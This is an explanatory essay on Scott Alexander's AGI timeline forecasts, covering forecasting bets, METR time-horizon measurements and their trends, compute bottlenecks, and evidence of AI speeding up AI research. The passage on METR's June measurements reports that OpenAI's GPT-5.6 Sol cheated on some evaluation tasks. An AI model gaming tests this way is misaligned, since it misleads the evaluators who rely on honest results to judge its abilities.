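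*People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026) quotes Alexander as answering that AGI "might take a few years to have effects this profound on the economy", and adding: "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." This was a counteroffer, though the article says he accepted the wager on condition of a longer period. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) summarises an interview from 18 February in which deBoer called it a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes an extravagant claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bet was still unsettled at that point.

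The charge fits people who had predicted mass unemployment within a couple of years better than it fits Alexander. His June figures imply only about a 30% chance of AGI by February 2029, and mass unemployment by then would require its economic effects to follow almost at once. His counteroffer was quite bold, because the same figures imply only about a 53% chance of AGI by February 2036. At even stakes, he would need nearly every future with AGI by then to break one of deBoer's limits. However, breaking any one of the 17 would be enough, and AI short of AGI or a shock unrelated to AI could also do that.

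Other people did agree on a simpler bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms, which the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others worked out on X in August. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't qualify. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so the bet favors them if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

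Alexander's figures imply a nearly 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2033. But in the scenario he considers most likely, GDP "goes vertical" only in the late 2030s and early 2040s, so someone who shared all his views about AGI could still reasonably side with Moll.

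## Why does he think AGI could arrive by 2027?

Alexander's main argument for his dates takes up one paragraph of the Astral Codex Ten post. It has four premises:

1. AI is already intelligent enough, in a certain sense, to do 90% of knowledge work jobs.
2. It can't yet do them because it is confused, shows little initiative, lacks awareness of its situation and makes things up.
3. These weaknesses are shrinking exponentially, so that the length of task AI can manage multiplies by the same factor in each equal period.
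4. If the trend continues, AI passes human level around the early end of his range, in 2027 or soon after.

Anyone certain of all four would give AGI by 2027 a much higher chance than 25%, so Alexander's figure allows for considerable doubt. His evidence for the exponential trend comes mainly from a graph by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, whose timelines Alexander mostly follows, calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

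### Is AI already smart enough?

Alexander bases the first premise on AI's ability to answer quantum physics problems. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics this year, which makes it even harder to argue that it lacks raw intelligence.

Abilities tend to be much less correlated in AI than in people. We could safely assume that a person who can solve such problems could learn to process insurance claims, but an AI could be brilliant at the problems and poor at processing claims. A physics problem has a clear statement and a definite answer, whereas a claims clerk may have to notice that a form contradicts a letter from last month and work out whom to ask about it.

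Confusion and a poor grasp of one's situation could also count as a lack of intelligence, at least of the kind that matters at work. Alexander allows for this by saying "in a certain sense", and the disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" means. His forecast depends more on whether the weaknesses he lists are the only ones, and on how fast they are going away. He concedes that today's AI might also be unsuitable for jobs for some deeper reason, which would show up only once AI had overcome those weaknesses.

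### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It suits Alexander's argument because longer tasks usually demand more of what he thinks AI lacks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A confused AI would soon lose track of those attempts.

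METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to a single slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates, mostly by experts.

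Each AI model then attempts every task six times, using software that lets it run tools. A program scores the results, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the model's predicted chance of success, P, on a task that takes a human time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here H is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is one half, and b controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance. For example, if H is 40 hours and b is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about four hours.

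A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate describes tasks of that length as a group, and results on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, not as doing one thousand-hour task.

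### How fast is the horizon growing?

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. In March 2025, it found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown. But the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so no one can tell from the data whether a slowdown is coming.

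Later estimates gave shorter doubling times. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its measure, which made the recent trend look faster still. The newest estimate, from METR's November 2026 update, is that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information cited in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

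| Estimate | Models it covers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, original measure | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days |
| METR, version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| METR's November 2026 update, as relayed by Faisal | Recent models | About 110 days |

Some of this acceleration came from changing the test. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different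 mix of difficulty.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another reason to distrust the speed of earlier gains. He re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

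In version 1.1, GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour. Much of the progress between them was therefore over this easy stretch, but growth hasn't slowed noticeably since. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in late 2025, and roughly a year later the best models had reached about 40 hours. That is nearly three doublings, or about one every four months, although the tasks changed again in between.

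### Have the tasks become too easy?

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the expanded version 1.1 of its task suite "nearly saturated". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long.

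In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. If the horizon doubles every four months, the difference between the lowest and highest figures equals about a year and a half of progress.

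METR's November update widened the range it could measure by adding new tasks, including longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal puts the time horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate.

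Timing people on such long tasks is expensive. Even in version 1.1, METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. ErnestScribbler also noted that even the doubling time could be wrong if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that METR's published data can't rule out.

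METR's analysis choices also affect forecasts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its model had cut recent horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut delays a forecast by little more than a month, while an error by a factor of 2.3 would shift it by about five months.

### Where does the trend lead?

If H0 is today's horizon and d is the doubling time, the horizon after a further time t is:

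H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

The calculation starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. A month of work is about 160 hours, four times as long, so reaching it takes two doublings. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, 50 times as long, so reaching it takes about 5.6 doublings. The table gives the dates for a doubling time of four months, which is close to the recent rate, and for the original seven months.

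| 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2 | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| One year | 5.6 | October 2028 | March 2030 |

At the end of 2027, the horizon would be about ten weeks at the faster rate and just under four weeks at the slower one. AGI would arrive by then on this trend alone only if a horizon of that length, measured on METR's tasks at 50% success, were enough for 90% of knowledge work jobs. If AGI needs a horizon of a year, the trend puts its arrival between late 2028 and early 2030. Both results fit Alexander's vague phrase about the early end of his schedule, but only the shorter required horizon supports 2027. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the doubling time, while a shortage of computing power could lengthen it.

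### How long a task is a job?

Nobody has established what horizon an AI needs to do a job. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. One reason is that METR times people who are new to the project, as a new hire or freelancer would be, and someone who knew it well might need much less time. An AI with a 40-hour horizon may therefore be able to do only what an experienced employee does in a few days.

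The length of a job also differs from the length of its tasks. A claims clerk may work for ten years but finish each claim within an hour. If task length were all that mattered, a horizon of an hour or two would be enough for this job, and AI reached that on METR's tasks in 2025. Since AI in late 2026 is still well short of AGI, something other than task length must be holding it back. A scientist's job might need a much longer horizon, unless the AI could break a year's project into week-long pieces and keep good enough notes to connect them.

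Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially, because no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of ability. A degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. Even with a seemingly natural unit like hours of human time, nobody knows whether going from one hour to two takes as much extra ability as going from one month to two.

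This doesn't stop anyone from predicting when the horizon will reach a month by assuming the past trend will continue. But it does make the next step of Alexander's argument harder, because he has to say what a month-long horizon is worth to an employer.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with precise instructions and results that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people and lack such automatic checks. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

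In follow-up research, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. If the horizon for some kind of work is 100 times shorter than for software, it is between six and seven doublings behind. It would reach today's software horizon in a little over two years if it doubled every four months, or in almost four years if it doubled every seven. Alexander's definition requires 90% of jobs, so his date depends more on the fields with short horizons.

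Horizons differ even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much AI agents speed up the company's own work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on inference (running a trained model). The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours on the research tasks, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

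*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most detailed case that METR's tasks overstate AI's abilities. Naam used Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to estimate various models' horizons on METR's test, then compared them with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if each doubling takes four months. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times longer than either company's.

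Naam's estimates may be too high even for METR's own tasks. He puts the best 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours. METR's November figure was only about 40 hours at 50% success, and 80% horizons are usually many times shorter than 50% ones. Part of his gap therefore probably comes from how he converts between the two measures rather than from the messiness of real work.

He also responds to other objections, that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks would matter a great deal at 80% success, because if 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Even so, OpenAI's 46%, which doesn't depend on Naam's conversion, is hard to reconcile with a horizon of a week.

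### Is 50% success good enough?

An employee who failed at half of all week-long assignments would probably not keep the job. On the illustrative curve from earlier, the 80% horizon is a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, or 3.3 doublings behind. Using the 80% horizon instead adds about 13 months to each date in the table's four-month column and almost two years to each date in the other column. On the same curve, the chance of success reaches 99% only for tasks of about one minute.

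METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. METR expects it to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two trends are very similar. If so, requiring higher reliability would delay AGI but not make it less likely to arrive eventually.

METR uses only successful human attempts to set a task's length, although the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%, which at the faster rate brings the dates forward by about two months at most.

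An AI can also retry a task with little effort. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 94% of the time. But GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so no number of retries would have raised its success rate on them much above two thirds. Retrying also works only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, which is easy for a program that passes or fails a test but much harder for a legal opinion.

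### Is situational awareness improving as fast?

For qualities that are harder to measure, such as situational awareness, Alexander relies on his impression. He writes that "subjectively it feels like" they are improving about as fast as time horizons. He admits this evidence is weak, but the impressions of someone who follows AI closely are some evidence where no good test exists. However, people see a model succeed or fail mainly on the tasks they choose to give it, and they can easily mistake a more fluent answer for better judgment.

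METR's November update includes tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the results didn't surprise him. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a computer can check success. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which line of research to pursue, because the right choice may not be clear for months.

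These results show that judgment lags behind coding, but a single round of tests can't show how fast judgment is improving. Naam offers some evidence on this: at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. But that covers only four months at one company, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

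Even a moderate difference in the speed of progress would shift the timeline by years. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon was about 12 minutes at the start of September. It would reach a full working day in mid-2028 if it doubled every four months, but not until early 2032 if it doubled once a year. The later date is closer to Alexander's median of 2034 than to 2027.

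## What could bring AGI sooner or delay it?

Alexander's only argument for dates earlier than his own is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research and each generation speeds up the making of the next. It is also one of the biggest unknowns in his model. Progress depends on both AI talent and compute (the computing power companies use to train AI, run it and experiment on it), and he says nobody knows how the two combine when there is far more talent than compute. Self-improvement could fizzle out for lack of compute, or it could "go vertical".

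### More researchers, same computers

AI research needs people or AIs to think of experiments and write the code, and chips to run the experiments on. Economists often describe such a combination with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let L be research labour and C the compute for experiments, both equal to 1 today. If the two have equal weights, research output P is:

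P = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Taxis and drivers have an elasticity near zero, because a firm with one taxi gains almost nothing from a hundredth driver. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, because a baker who is short of one can use the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C.

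Suppose AI gives a company 100 times as much research labour while its compute stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | About 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.87 | About 7 times | About 100 times |
| 1 | 10 times | Unlimited |
| 2 | About 30 times | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour brings nearly all the benefit that any increase could. The benefit also depends on how much weight labour is given. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, uses an elasticity of 1 but gives labour only 12% to 35% of the total weight. With those weights and the note's allowance for diminishing returns, 100 times the labour would multiply output by 1.6 to 5, rather than by 10.

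Even a tenfold gain could be a single jump, because progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* expresses this condition as a number, r, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because doubling the effort then more than doubles the number of AI researchers, and slows down if r is below 1. Good ideas get harder to find, and researchers who work in parallel often duplicate one another's work, both of which keep r low.

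### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project built the AI Futures Model to simulate this loop. It measures capability by effective compute, which is a company's training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Ten times the compute and software three times as efficient make 30 times the effective compute. As effective compute grows, the loop runs as follows:

1. AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, which adds to the company's coding labour.
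2. The model combines coding labour with experiment compute in a constant-elasticity function, which gives the speed at which the company gets through experiments.
3. It multiplies that speed by research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. AI gradually takes this over as well.
4. The result makes software more efficient, though each gain takes more effort than the last, and better software raises effective compute again.

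*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) models this loop from today's AI to the Automated Coder, then to an AI that matches the best human researcher's taste, and finally to superintelligence. With Eli Lifland's settings, better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median simulation, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before, so progress would slow without more compute or better coding. This wide range of results leaves Alexander's question open.

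Assumptions about the loop can move dates by years. When the group replaced the model behind *AI 2027*, its date for a superhuman coder became about five years later, moving from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it fully automates coding. Another year came from counting experiment compute, which the old model had left out.

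According to METR's note, the AI Futures Model's median value of ρ for labour and compute is −0.15, which makes the elasticity about 0.87. Kwa asked Lifland why the group didn't use 1. Lifland answered that unlimited compute would then bring unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which he considers implausible. Kwa doesn't find it so implausible, and thinks the choice matters little anyway because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant years. The table supports him, since a hundredfold increase gives seven times the output at an elasticity of 0.87 and ten times at 1.

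Other assumptions matter far more. One setting in the AI Futures Model controls whether each doubling of AI's time horizon gets easier, and Kwa found that changing it could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. His own model has eight settings instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It puts 99% automation of AI research in late 2032. That date depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much better AI must become to automate the next part of the work.

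### Coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project had similar doubts about time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1.

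Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. The uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. An experiment by METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4 on average in April, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa argues that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merge each day plausibly implies an uplift above 2. If Kokotajlo's other figures stay the same, a starting uplift of 1.2 would put the Automated Coder in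 about May 2029, and a starting uplift of 4 would put it in about September 2027. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it until early 2030. The growth rate of uplift therefore matters more than its present level, and the evidence on growth comes largely from surveys of one company's staff.

The other new method uses AI companies' revenue. Its simplest form, which the group described in December 2025, assumes that revenue of about $20 billion keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, reaching $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group finds something silly in this, since every earlier technology boom levelled off. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. But each method assumes that a recent trend will continue, so a general slowdown in AI could make all three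 wrong together.

### Why Lifland expects AGI later than Kokotajlo

In August, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. They disagree mostly about the chance that something holds AI up for a long time. Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland gave it a 10% chance by June 2027, only five months later than Kokotajlo, but a 90% chance only by October 2070.

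Forecasts depend partly on the settings forecasters choose. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also assumed slightly faster growth in time horizons than Lifland did.

The rest comes from adjustments outside the model. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a shortage of data. He had made a similar correction to the group's earlier model and was glad of it. Kokotajlo also added a year, although he intuitively expected an earlier date. He found it hard to believe that the Automated Coder was more than five years off when AI had improved so much in the previous five. He also expects AI that speeds up research to help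 find whatever abilities it still lacks.

Alexander sides with Lifland partly because he agrees with him more often in conversation, and partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons". His most substantial reason is that Kokotajlo's view seems to need a multi-step argument, which Alexander can't entirely follow, for why compute bottlenecks won't slow algorithmic progress. His caution is sensible, because published estimates of this effect differ sharply.

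### Could compute hold research back?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from data on research compute and wages. In their baseline model, labour and compute were strong substitutes, which corresponds to a gain of more than tenfold in the table. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the elasticity fell to about zero, which corresponds to no gain. The data were limited, and the answer depended almost entirely on whether companies must test new ideas on models nearly as large as their best ones.

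Human labour can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people had to do the other 10%, research could go at most ten times as fast, however many AIs the company ran. Cheaper AI wouldn't raise that limit, but AI that could also do half of the remaining work would raise it to twenty times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds possible shortages of compute for running AI researchers, compute for training new models, and data. Progress could therefore stall even if experiments needed little compute.

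### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI development had sped up at Anthropic, using internal data that companies rarely show to outsiders. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the 11-week investigation covered model performance, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and included about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

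If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the pace of progress is proportional to research output, and labour and compute have equal weights, AI would have to multiply labour by nine at an elasticity of 0.5, but by only a little more than three at an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of zero, no increase in labour would be enough. METR's estimate, if correct, is therefore strong evidence against the most pessimistic view of compute, but it does little to show which of the moderate views is right.

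The estimate is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Even so, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met its definition of dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously found it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

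A good rival explanation is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that was still growing in late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced its reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this explanation, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

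METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in late 2025. Its 80% figure refers to the current acceleration, and its team saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not. But the rival explanation predicts a single doubling at each company. A second doubling at either one, without a new training method to explain it, would be much stronger evidence for self-improvement.

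### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

Another sign of acceleration comes from the pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

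AI assistance is only one possible cause of the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused compute. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model from around the time of the break as the result of two years of research. This also fits the data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A company that resumes progress after a long standstill will show a sharp break whether or not AI helped it. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact.

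A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, and much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning. Broad capability indices show no break like the one in the loss. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. The seven-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how much sooner AGI might arrive.

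In *Updates from METR report*, a response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI automating research soon, because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion after that, because a shortage of compute could still become serious later. But AGI by Alexander's definition doesn't require an explosion. If the pace of progress doubled and stayed there, eight years of work would take four, which would bring Alexander's median forward from 2034 to about 2030.

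### A compute shortage around 2028

Alexander's strongest reason for delay is a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028. He worries that algorithmic progress may depend on compute more than he expected, in which case a shortage would slow it too.

Forecasters already allow for something similar. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that limits on chip production, investment and energy will soon slow the growth of compute. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it lowered its projections of a leading company's compute and staff, which delayed its predicted date for a superhuman coder by about a year. In METR's simpler model, a company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which growth gradually slows to 1.25-fold a year by 2058.

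How much this would matter depends on how fast algorithms keep improving. METR's note assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year, which means effective compute now grows 13-fold a year. If growth in compute dropped at once to 1.25-fold and software kept its pace, effective compute would still grow more than sixfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiples, that is nearly 30% slower. Alexander worries that software would slow down too, because researchers would lack compute for experiments. If software efficiency then grew only 2.5-fold a year, progress on the same scale would slow by more than half.

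Some algorithms also work better at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a small run, but four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Anyone who measured the fourfold gain and expected more like it would overestimate future gains if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks this effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, when compute has grown only a little. He is guessing about their internal methods, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

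A shortage is likely to delay AGI if it hasn't arrived by 2028, but it would add many years only if it slowed progress in both chips and algorithms. It would also weaken self-improvement just when AI researchers became plentiful. This supports Alexander's choice of a median well after the dates from simple extrapolation.

### Too little expert data

Alexander also suggests that AI progress may be harder near the top of the human range than near the bottom, because there is less training data. Millions of people write competent business letters, but few are brilliant at deciding whether to settle a lawsuit, and they seldom write down how they decide.

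This is a better argument for a long gap between AGI and superhuman AI than for a late AGI, since most knowledge work jobs need only ordinary competence. But data on ordinary jobs is also incomplete. An experienced claims clerk may know which garages inflate their bills without ever having written it down. Lifland lengthened his timelines partly because the AI Futures Model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. He thinks modeling data separately would make the AGI forecast slightly later, at least if companies can't rely fully on synthetic (AI-generated) training data.

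Better use of existing data has already brought large gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took public training methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on every pairing of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better methods. Companies can evidently get much more from the web by selecting and cleaning it better. But if data has been the main source of progress, running out of ways to improve it would also slow progress more. The experiment used at most 10^19 operations per model, a tiny fraction of what the leading companies use, so its results may not hold at their scale.

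Reinforcement learning can get around the shortage of data where a computer can check the answer, because an AI can learn from its own successes without seeing an expert's solution. Epoch AI found that AI's recent acceleration was mostly in areas where answers are easy to check. A shortage of data is therefore most likely to delay AGI in jobs that depend on judgment and private knowledge, and Alexander's 90% includes many of these jobs.

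### Learning on the job

An AI model normally stops learning when its training ends, whereas a new employee keeps getting better at the job. The model can keep notes or reread old files, which Alexander calls "hackish scratchpads", but he thinks this may not replace continuous learning and memory.

The difference would be easy to miss in most tests, because the AI starts afresh after each task. Suppose a model and a graduate both make mistakes in a third of their reports in the first week, but within a year the graduate's error rate falls to 2% while the model's stays the same. A test based on the first week's work would rate them equal. Keeping notes would help the model follow rules it can write down, such as a client's preferred format, but would help less with sensing which clients will complain.

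In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo says the discussion of AI's supposed limits has left him "very unimpressed", but he makes an exception for continual learning and data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. He thought there had been some progress on both, but wouldn't have been surprised if it covered only a small part of the distance to human level. He also thought it plausible that human-level continual learning was only a few years away.

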